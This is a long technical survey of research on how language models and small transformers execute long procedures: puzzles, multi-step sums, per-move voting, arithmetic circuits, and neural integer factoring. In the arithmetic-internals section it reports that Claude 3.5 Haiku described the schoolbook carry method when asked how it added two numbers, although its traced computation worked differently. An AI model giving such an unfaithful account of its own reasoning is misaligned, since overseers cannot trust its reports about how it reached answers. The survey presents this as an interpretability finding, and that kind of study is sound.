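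*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as further evidence that such models do not reason reliably on problems unlike their training data. Sean Goedecke replied in a blog post that the Tower of Hanoi algorithm appears repeatedly in training data, so including it in the prompt should not help much.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the Tower of Hanoi test exceeded the models' output limits, since a full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. When the prompt instead asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models wrote one with very high accuracy. The comment also objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three cannot carry six or more pairs across under the puzzle's safety rule.

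The River Crossing objection is decisive for those instances, but output limits do not explain the failures at eight disks. In material added to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple researchers answered that eight disks need only 255 moves and that the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. With ten disks, it usually came within the first 100 moves. They removed towers of more than 12 disks from the experiment.

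Some models may also have stopped before attempting every step on large towers. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that models wrote less on large instances, possibly because the full answer would not fit. The error-accumulation models above do not cover this kind of failure, since they assume that the model attempts every step.

The collapse persisted in somewhat newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. Utsho and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a model running a real algorithm should decline gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests brittle heuristics. But they also give the formula p^t for accuracy on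 the Tower of Hanoi, where p is the chance of getting each move right and t = 2^n − 1 is the number of moves for n disks. Because t grows exponentially, accuracy would also fall abruptly for a model that applies the right algorithm with a small constant error rate, so the shape of the curve can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

### Long runs with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

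Nearly all the models tested without a chain of thought got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over the conversation, contrary to the independent-error model.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, the largest models were almost perfect, so the length of the text did not cause their errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This probably happens because training on text teaches a model to continue in the same manner, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

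Larger models were still prone to self-conditioning, but it disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did not lower their accuracy. Reasoning can only protect a model in this way if the model can still see the original inputs.

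In a second test, models received all the words at once. The table gives the largest number of words at which each model found the correct sum at least 80 per cent of the time, and the constant error rate per step that would produce this result.

| Model (2025) | Steps | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
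| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Guo and colleagues put their halfway point at 19 to 31 steps, but GPT-5's result shows that this range is not a general limit on reasoning models. However, a sum is an easy case because it does not require 2,176 dependent steps. A model can add the numbers in groups, and constant-depth threshold circuits can add them all at once.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a more sequential test by Pai and Xian, in which a model carried a written state through 196 dependent tool calls. The model lost count of the rounds when it had to track them implicitly. In the citing paper's own tests, a written counter stayed correct.

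Long tasks were still hard for the models of autumn 2026. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives AI agents up to three hours for each command-line task. Many models made substantial partial progress on hard tasks without finishing them. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for moving 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Both benchmarks test planning and design as well as execution, so they are weak evidence about how reliably these models apply a known rule.

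### Voting on every move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, all 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed that position to the next call, so the prompt did not grow or accumulate earlier mistakes.

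For each move, the program collected answers until one answer was a fixed number of votes ahead of every other. The effect of this rule is easiest to calculate if all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Let p be the chance that a vote is right and k the required lead. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. It has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the chance of choosing the wrong answer is

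$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

If votes are independent and right 99 per cent of the time, and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99⁴ to 1, or about 96 million to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, the expected number of wrong moves is about 0.01, compared with about 10,500 without voting, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99 per cent. This takes an average of only 4.1 votes per move. Each extra vote in the required lead reduces the error rate by a further factor of 99, so the lead need only grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of moves.

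The actual run needed a lead of only three votes, because gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. The program also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, mainly because these were signs of confused reasoning that could produce more than one wrong vote on the same move.

Voting on whole solutions does not work nearly as well. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task would be entirely right, so a vote would rarely include more than one correct attempt. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over final answers only slightly increased the length of task a model could execute.

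The method needs a known division of the task into steps, and a state small enough to pass from one call to the next. Voting also doesn't reduce the number of steps. Trial division is just as easy to split into steps, but testing the 8.6 billion candidate divisors for a product of two 34-bit primes would take more than 50 billion votes. This assumes 99 per cent accuracy on each candidate and voting until one answer leads by six, which would keep the expected number of errors below 0.01.

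### Steps where most votes are wrong

Above all, voting requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If each vote is right only 40 per cent of the time and the wrong votes all agree, voting until one answer leads by four selects the wrong answer 84 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten raises this to 98 per cent.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, supplying the optimal strategy and using a separate model call for each move. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 per cent on every move for up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but the models got a few moves wrong more than half the time. With a required lead of three, GPT-5.2 solved Checkers Jumping in every run with 14 pieces per side, in no runs with 15 and in 96 per cent of runs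 with 16. Length alone cannot explain this pattern, because the solution gets longer with every extra piece.

The difficult moves usually involved a long block of identical pieces. The models chose a legal move but then wrote one piece too many or too few when copying out the board. Different models failed on different moves.

Starting a few moves earlier often helped the models predict a move correctly. GPT-5.2 got one difficult move right half the time when given only the position before it, but every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward. Pushkin and Abbé therefore have the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes on a single move disagree, and they combine predictions from overlapping sequences. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate at 15 pieces per side from 0 to 100 per cent. For o4-mini at 13 pieces, the success rate rose from 0 to 76 per cent, while average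 token use rose from about 1.5 million to 7 million per solution.

These results show that splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and voting on each one does not work for every task. Completely isolating each step stops earlier errors from spreading, but it also removes information that can help the model avoid new ones.

### Missing algorithm or faulty execution

The models may have failed the puzzles because they never had a general algorithm and relied on patterns that stop working on larger instances. Alternatively, they may have had the right algorithm but made occasional errors in executing it. A correct program for 15 disks is only partial evidence for the second explanation, since a model could recall a well-known program without being able to carry out its steps.

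Repeating the same step is more informative, because random errors should vary between attempts. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves of the Tower of Hanoi and found no move that it got wrong both times. Its performance also stayed steady across a million positions, very few of which it can have memorised. These results are strong evidence of execution noise for this puzzle when the strategy is supplied. The recurring errors in Checkers Jumping are systematic, but most come from miscopying the board rather than choosing the wrong move.

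Raju and Netrapalli ruled out a memorised solution in another way, by labelling the disks in random order and giving the model an explicit rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, in line with their noise formula. In their experiments on ordinary addition, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors fit the first explanation better. The errors followed no smooth curve until the prompt prescribed one algorithm for all lengths, which suggests that the model had been switching between methods.

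The most direct test is to change an intermediate result and see whether the answer changes with it. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) inserted a state from a different problem into a model's working. Models that wrote out the state after every step tended to continue from the inserted state and solve the problem it came from, as a step-by-step procedure should. When the reasoning of models that wrote out the state only occasionally was disturbed, they often reached the right answer to the original problem through incorrect steps. Their final answers depended only loosely on the written steps, so a correct answer was poor evidence that they had executed the algorithm.

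## Addition, multiplication and other arithmetic

Threshold circuits of constant depth can add and multiply numbers of any length, and fixed-depth transformers with enough padding can simulate these circuits. Too few layers is therefore unlikely to be the general reason why transformers fail to add or multiply reliably. The cause may be training, the way the numbers are written, or occasional execution errors.

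### Adding from the left and from the right

People write numbers with the most significant digit first, but carries move from right to left. For example, 44444 + 55555 = 99999, while 44444 + 55556 = 100000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs. A language model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the whole chain of carries before it produces the first token.

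If the model writes the units digit first, each step needs only one column and the incoming carry. The model can recover that carry from the previous column's digits and the digit it has just written. Suppose the previous column contained 8 and 5, and the model wrote 4. Since 8 + 5 is 13, the column's total must have been 14, so the next column receives a carry of 1.

In 2023, Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. When the answers in the training data began with the units digit, about 2,500 examples were enough for near-perfect accuracy. With answers in the usual order, 10,000 examples were not enough. The transformers still failed on numbers longer than those in the training data.

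Part of the remaining difficulty is finding the two digits that belong to the same column. With ordinary position encodings, the distance between them changes with the length of the numbers. In 2024, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined reversed digits with labels that marked matching columns, and their networks, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, could add numbers of 100 digits. But success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

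In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues built the alignment of digits into the position encoding. The vector added to each digit encodes its place within its own number, so the units digits of both numbers share one vector and the tens digits share another. During training, the position count starts at a random value to prepare the network for longer numbers. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the best networks were right on 99 per cent of additions with 100-digit numbers. This generalisation is impressive but not exact, and the designers supplied the alignment that the network would otherwise have had to learn.

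*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers and writing just the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most of the models made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers grew. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4 per cent of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5.

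One kind of error is getting a borderline carry wrong, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. About a fifth of columns are borderline. Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 such columns, which typically have about 75 digits, and compared the position of the first carry error with the predictions of a statistical model that assumes errors are independent. The match was often close, though several language models did better than predicted on the last borderline column.

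The other kind of error is misalignment, in which the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. Asked for 555555 + 123456, it might start writing the answer to 5555550 + 123456. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. However, models that read one digit per token misaligned numbers more often overall, so grouping digits may help when all the groups have the same length.

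### The middle digits of a product

The table below works out 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, with columns numbered from the right, starting at 0.

| Column | Products of digits | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| 1 | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| 2 | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
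| 5 | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

In general, let a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, … be the digits of the two numbers, starting with the units. The total t_k for column k and the digit c_k written there are

$$t_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\left\lfloor\frac{t_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor,\qquad c_k=t_k\bmod 10,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and no carry enters column 0.

In 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the thousands digit depends on all eight input digits. Four products of digits fall in the thousands column, and six more contribute through the carry. Changing 1234 to 1235 gives 7,012,330, in which five of the seven digits are different. The first and last digits are easier. The last digit depends only on 4 × 8, and the leading digits of the inputs are usually enough to estimate the first.

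In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 per cent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 per cent of the time. Its wrong answers often had the right first and last digits. When they trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplications, it became almost perfect on sizes it had seen but still failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data and had not learned a general procedure. Those scores are now out of date. Later experiments have explained why the middle digits are so hard to learn.

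### Training a network to multiply

In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues described a way to train a network to multiply without writing out its working. The first training examples include every step. Each later stage deletes more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and the answer remain. With this method GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on products of two nine-digit numbers, whereas with ordinary training it did not learn to multiply numbers longer than four digits.

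Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, applied the method to a much smaller network, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the units digits first. The training examples initially included the working, which for 12 × 34 would contain the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408. They removed eight tokens of working at each stage, and after 13 passes through the data the network answered all 1,000 test problems correctly.

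When trained only on questions and answers, the same network got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but about 1 per cent of whole products, even on its training data. A 12-layer network did no better. Two layers were evidently enough to represent the function at this length, so the failure came from training.

Bai and colleagues examined the successful network and found how it handles the pairs of digits. Column 2 of 1234 × 5678, for example, needs 2 × 8, 3 × 7 and 4 × 6.

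1. At the position of the 8, attention heads in the first layer read the 2 and the 8, so the vector there holds information about this pair.
2. At the position of the 6, one first-layer head reads the 3 and the 7, while another reads the 4 and the 6.
3. Other positions store the pairs that determine the incoming carry.
4. When the network is about to write the digit for column 2, heads in the second layer collect the stored information from these positions.

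Bai and colleagues could also estimate the column's total, t_k, well directly from the second layer's vectors. In the network with ordinary training, the estimates were much worse, and changing an early input digit often had no effect on middle digits that should have depended on it.

With ordinary training, the model quickly learned columns 0 and 1 and the leftmost column, and later column 2, but it never learned columns 3 to 6. All the remaining error came from those columns, and their gradients did not vanish, but the loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a setting of the weights that small changes cannot improve.

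To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues added a second training goal. Two heads in the second layer had to produce the total t_k at each column as well as help predict the digit. The two-layer network then reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing any written working. As with secret parities, feedback on an intermediate result let the model learn a task on which training had stalled. The explanation may be less complete for large pretrained models, because in an earlier experiment they cite, a two-billion-parameter model reached 95 per cent with ordinary training before it stopped improving.

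*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing each number in a single line. Long multiplication on a two-dimensional grid of digit products involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it by repeating a local rule. But the grid already pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, which was the hardest part for Bai's network to learn. A local rule also needs more rounds for longer numbers, because a carry can move only a limited distance in each round. The result shows how much a good representation can help, but not how a standard transformer would find it.

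A network that writes out its working can still fail if it has to do the hardest step all at once. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer network to split a problem such as 983 × 43 into six simple products, such as 900 × 40 = 36,000, and then add them in a single step. The products that the paper checked were correct, but the network answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. It got no multi-digit products right in the strict test, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. The paper attributes the failure to the number of layers. Training is at least as likely a cause, since Bai's two-layer network combines ten or more products of digits, although it has the advantage of writing the units first.

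### Leading models without tools

The best language models of 2026 multiply far better than GPT-4 did, even without writing any steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off and the word "Answer:" already in place. Most scored above 90 per cent when multiplying three-digit numbers but could not multiply five-digit numbers. On four-digit numbers, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6 per cent after seeing ten solved examples, compared with GPT-4's earlier 4 per cent.

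Some of these models did better on four-digit multiplication when filler tokens came before the answer. But when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in one open model from using information from the question, the filler still helped in tests without solved examples. In those tests, at least, the improvement cannot have come from extra computation on the numbers.

Tests of shorter calculations have become too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered all 500 arithmetic problems correctly without writing out their reasoning. The problems were short expressions, so the result does not show how well either model handles long numbers.

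Tests on longer products support less exact conclusions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50 per cent accuracy for multiplications of up to eight digits, smaller models collapsed at four, and all of them failed at 15. The same models could add large numbers. Schoolbook multiplication of two 15-digit numbers takes 225 single-digit products, so an error rate of 0.3 per cent per product would halve the accuracy.

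*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that its author updated in June 2026, asked models for seven fixed products, five times each. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models solved six of the seven, and no model solved the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. A year later, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. But the hardest product is a well-known curiosity, so a model could have memorised the answer. The test also does not separate answers with written reasoning from answers without it.

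Giving a model the same problem repeatedly can give some indication of whether its errors are random. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight reasoning models add and multiply numbers of up to ten digits, attempting each problem 32 times. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once, which suggests that some made random errors while others kept failing on the same problems.

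### What trained language models do inside

For short sums, researchers have found methods inside language models that look nothing like schoolbook addition. In a 2025 study of three models with six to eight billion parameters, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that the vector for a number a has one part that grows in proportion to a and other parts that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a period T, the repeating part consists of

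$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad\text{and}\quad\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},$$

which give a position on a circle, as the hand of a clock does. A growing part combined with a circular one traces a helix.

Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. On the circle with period 10, only a number's last digit matters, so 36 lies six tenths of the way round and 59 lies nine tenths. Their angles add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of the digit 5. The circle with period 100 and the growing part help determine the rest of the answer.

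In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel path used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its explanation was not a reliable account of the computation.

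Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons, mainly in Llama models, and found that they implement a collection of simple rules of thumb. One neuron may raise the scores of all answers in a certain range, and another may raise the scores of all answers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. The combined effect of these rules usually gives the correct answer the highest score. This fits the other two accounts, since ranges correspond to approximate size and remainders to periodic features.

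Bai's multiplication network also uses periodic features. A small set of waves reconstructs its final vectors for the ten digits almost perfectly. Plotted in three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to the first. The network trained the ordinary way has no such visible structure.

Errors can also be consistent with these mechanisms. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small open-weight models and let them write only the answer. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1 per cent. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity in 92.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 44 per cent by chance. The model seems to have kept the answer's approximate size and the tens digit's parity while losing the exact value.

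The pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models. Bolton and colleagues measured only outputs, so they do not know whether a feature with period 2 caused the pattern. In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one, which suggests faulty carries.

An estimate and the last digit are enough to determine a short sum, but they quickly become inadequate as the numbers get longer. If a ten-digit sum is near 5 billion, an estimate within 1 per cent leaves about 100 million possible answers, and knowing the last digit reduces these to about 10 million. Longer sums need an estimate and a last digit for each part of the number, and a way to pass carries between the parts. That may be why a model that adds two-digit numbers perfectly has no exact procedure for numbers of every length.

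### Greatest common divisors and Collatz steps

For some functions, accuracy depends strongly on the number base. One example is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers, which is 12 for 24 and 60. The manual for Int2Int, a program for training transformers on mathematical problems, describes a network trained on this function with 300,000 random pairs of integers in base 1000, where each "digit" is a number from 0 to 999 (Charton (2025), in *Int2Int*). The network answered 8,323 of 10,000 test questions correctly.

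All 8,323 correct answers were 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 or 40. These numbers all divide 1000, so in base 1000 the last digit alone shows whether a number is divisible by any of them, just as the last decimal digit shows whether a number is even, whereas divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on every digit.

The high score is therefore misleading. The greatest common divisor of two large random numbers equals k with probability 6/(π²k²), so it is 1 in about 61 per cent of cases. A network that learned only the divisors visible in the last digits would score 84 per cent in base 10 or 1000, because the probabilities for all products of 2s and 5s add up to that figure. It would score 95 per cent in base 30 and 61 per cent in base 11.

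In his original 2023 study of the problem, François Charton found that when a network got the greatest common divisor of two numbers wrong, it gave the largest divisor it had learned that divides both numbers. If the correct answer was 12, a network working in base 10 would typically answer 4, and for 21 it would answer 1. Networks trained on ordinary random numbers learned at most 38 of the first 100 possible answers. This rose to 73 when small numbers were as common as large ones in the training data, and to 91 when large divisors were also made more common, but the networks still did not compute the function exactly.

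In 2025, Charton and Ashvni Narayanan found a similar dependence on the base with the Collatz sequence. Its rule replaces an even number n by n/2 and an odd number by (3n + 1)/2. They trained networks on a longer step, which takes an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 7, the odd rule gives 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives the correct output, 13.

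The calculation has two loops, and their lengths depend on the last binary digits of the input. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, and its three final ones mean that the odd rule applies three times. Accuracy reached 99.7 per cent in bases 24 and 32 but only 37 per cent in base 11 and 25 per cent in base 3. The last binary digits are easy to find in the bases with high accuracy. In base 32, the last digit determines the last five binary digits.

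During training, the networks learned one group of inputs at a time, where each group shared the same final binary digits. Their accuracy was almost perfect on the groups they had learned and below 1 per cent on the rest. In more than 90 per cent of their errors, they used the wrong loop lengths but did the arithmetic for those lengths correctly. For example, a network that applied the odd rule only twice to 7 would stop at 17. The hard part was determining how many times to repeat each operation, which a program finds by running the loop.

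### Multiplication with a modulus

*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied modular arithmetic to try to attack lattice cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The attacker sees lists of numbers a, each with a noisy value of the dot product a · s (the sum of the products of matching entries) modulo a prime q, and wants to find the secret list s. Wenger and colleagues first tested whether transformers could learn the arithmetic without noise.

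In the simplest case, a and s are single numbers, and the network has to predict a × s modulo q for a fixed, unknown s. One-layer transformers learned this to 95 per cent accuracy for q up to 22 bits, or about 4 million. They needed 10q to 50q training examples, although only q different inputs exist. Even with 10q random examples, fewer than one input in 20,000 would be missing from training, so the accuracy does not show whether the transformers learned a general method or memorised the answers.

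The base mattered here too. With the same limit of 90 million examples, networks succeeded for q up to 21 bits in bases 3 and 7, but only up to 18 bits in base 5. Unlike the results for common divisors, this pattern has no evident explanation in number theory, and Wenger and colleagues do not offer one.

Lists of two numbers were much harder than single numbers. Networks passed 90 per cent when q was 251, 367 or 967, but reached only 30 per cent when q was 1471. That case has about 2.2 million possible inputs, roughly as many as the largest single-number tasks that networks had learned, so the number of inputs cannot fully explain the difficulty. Every network failed on longer lists.

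The networks did much better when every entry of the secret was 0 or 1. The dot product is then the sum of some of the entries of a, modulo q. With q = 2, this would be the parity of a secret subset of bits. With lists of four numbers, accuracy exceeded 99.5 per cent for q of up to 29 bits. The largest of these tasks has about 2^116 possible inputs, far too many to memorise, so the networks must have learned which entries to add and how to reduce the sum modulo q. Wenger and colleagues still got above 85 per cent for lists of six and eight numbers with q of up to 22 bits, but did not reach high accuracy on longer lists.

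## Learning to factor integers from examples

Researchers can easily generate as many factoring examples as they like for training networks. They have trained networks on such examples for more than two decades, but these networks still factor only numbers that an ordinary program can factor in a fraction of a second.

### Attempts before 2026

In 2002, Meletiou and colleagues gave a network each number as a single decimal quantity, and its output was exactly right for about 5 per cent of test numbers below 10,000. In *Neural Networks Following a Binary Approach Applied to the Integer Prime-Factorization Problem*, Jansen and Nakayama (2005) wrote the numbers in binary and trained networks with one hidden layer to output the smaller prime factor. Single networks found it for 53 per cent of unseen numbers below 10,000 and 28 per cent below 1,000,000. Averaging the outputs of three networks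 raised these figures to 62 and 37 per cent.

Many of these problems were easy because one factor was small. When a number below 10,000 is the product of two odd primes, the smaller prime is 3, 5 or 7 about half the time. The networks did worse as the smaller prime grew, and RSA relies on large primes.

Jansen and Nakayama also counted near misses, because one can change a few bits of a wrong answer and test each result by division. For numbers below 1,000,000, 90 per cent of the averaged answers had at most four wrong bits out of ten. The last bit is always 1, so trying every way to change up to four of the other nine takes up to 255 divisions, which is more than the 167 needed to divide by every odd prime below 1,000.

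Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2022), in *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations*, built a network that needs no training examples. It stores a vector for every candidate prime, whose entries are angles proportional to the prime's logarithm, so adding the angles for two primes gives the vector for their product. Each of two groups of neurons holds a mixture of candidates and refines it using the other group's current estimate, until they settle on one pair. To factor 603,329 = 757 × 797, the network stored 26,135 primes, whereas trial division finds 757 on the 378th odd candidate. The required vector length grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored primes, which grows exponentially with the number of bits in the integer being factored.

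Blake (2023), in *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer*, tried to learn a simpler property, the ratio of the two primes. Fermat's method quickly factors a number whose two factors are close together, and an 1895 extension works for other numbers, given a good enough estimate of the ratio. Blake hoped to narrow the ratio down with a series of yes-or-no questions. For 426-bit semiprimes, a small network was 72 per cent accurate at predicting whether the ratio was between 2 and 3, when Blake had expected it to do no better than chance.

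The way Blake generated the data can explain this score even if the network did no factoring. The program chose the smaller prime from a range that depended on the ratio, then kept only products with exactly 426 bits, so every number with a ratio between 2 and 3 was below about 1.5 × 2^425, while the others went up to almost 2 × 2^425. Answering yes whenever the number is below about 1.32 × 2^425 is right about 72 per cent of the time. Blake had warned that an accidental bias in the data might be responsible.

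In *Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization*, Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Bārzdiņš (2023) had more success by training a network to repair partly wrong answers. During training, the network received a product and a noisy version of its two factors, and had to predict the correct bits. To factor a new number, the program started from random bits and applied the network thousands of times, checking after each step whether the two proposed factors gave the right product. It factored 98 per cent of 32-bit numbers within 8,192 steps and 31 per cent of 40-bit numbers within 16,384. It also factored some numbers of up to 56 bits.

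Freivalds and colleagues kept the test primes out of the training data, so the network could not have memorised them. Its guesses were also better than chance. A random selection of 16,384 different odd numbers below 2^20 would include a factor of a given 40-bit semiprime only about 6 per cent of the time. But the number of steps the network needed grew exponentially with the length of the semiprime. It could take several minutes on numbers in this range, while Pollard's rho method factors a 56-bit number in about 0.03 seconds.

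### Filling in masked bits

In November 2026, O'Donoghue and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger study of the same general approach, diffusion. They write each problem as a string of bits. If the factors have at most k bits, the string has 2k bits for the product n, then k bits for the larger prime p and k for the smaller prime q. With k = 7, the string for 8051 is 01111101110011, followed by 1100001 (97) and 1010011 (83).

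The training procedure replaces a block of consecutive bits in each factor, from a single bit to the whole factor, with mask tokens, and a transformer predicts the factor bits. Each example goes through the network twice. Between passes, the procedure overwrites some of the factor bits with the network's own predictions, so the network learns to correct mistakes as well as fill gaps.

To factor a new number, the program starts with both factors completely masked and repeats the following steps:

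1. The network estimates the probability that each factor bit is 1.
2. The program uses these probabilities to draw a complete guess for both factors.
3. It masks a new, randomly placed block in each factor, then returns the string to the network along with the previous probabilities.

The blocks shrink as the process continues, down to a single bit at the end. The program multiplies the two factors only after the last step, to check the answer. Running more steps helps because each wrong bit gets more chances to be masked again and corrected.

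The table compares three of these networks with trial division. The first two have 325 million weights and the third has 12 billion.

| Bits per factor | Training examples per possible pair of primes | Correct after 1,024 steps | Correct after 16,384 steps | Maximum trial divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 266 | 64.6% | 87.6% | 16,384 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 1.9% | 8.3% | 524,288 |
| 34 | 1 for every 160 million pairs | 0% | 0% | 8.6 billion |

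With 15-bit factors, the network still fails on about one number in eight after 16,384 steps, whereas 16,384 trial divisions always succeed. A step also requires far more computation than a division, because running 325 million weights on a 60-bit string takes roughly 40 billion arithmetic operations.

The test numbers did not appear in the training data, but their prime factors did. Only 3,512 primes are below 2^15, and the network saw each of them about 930,000 times on average. It also saw nearly every other product of two such primes, typically hundreds of times. It may therefore have learned facts about individual primes rather than a general way to factor. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the shared primes help the network. Unlike Freivalds and colleagues, they did not test it on products of primes missing from the training data.

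### Searching one bit at a time

O'Donoghue and colleagues also combined the network with beam search, which keeps a limited number of the most promising partial answers. The search fixes the bits of the two factors in turn, starting from the most significant. Before each decision, the network runs five times on every partial answer to estimate the next bit. The program then makes two extensions of each partial answer, one with a 0 and one with a 1, discards any that are arithmetically impossible, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

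For example, 8,051 is the product of two factors, p and q, each written with seven bits. If p started with 0, it would be at most 63, and q would be at most 127. Their product would be at most 8,001, which is too small, so p must start with 1, and so must q for the same reason. If both started with 11, each would be at least 96, and their product would be at least 9,216, which is too large. Only three possibilities remain for the first two bits of p and q: 11 and 10, 10 and 11, or 10 and 10. The search ranks these by the network's probabilities.

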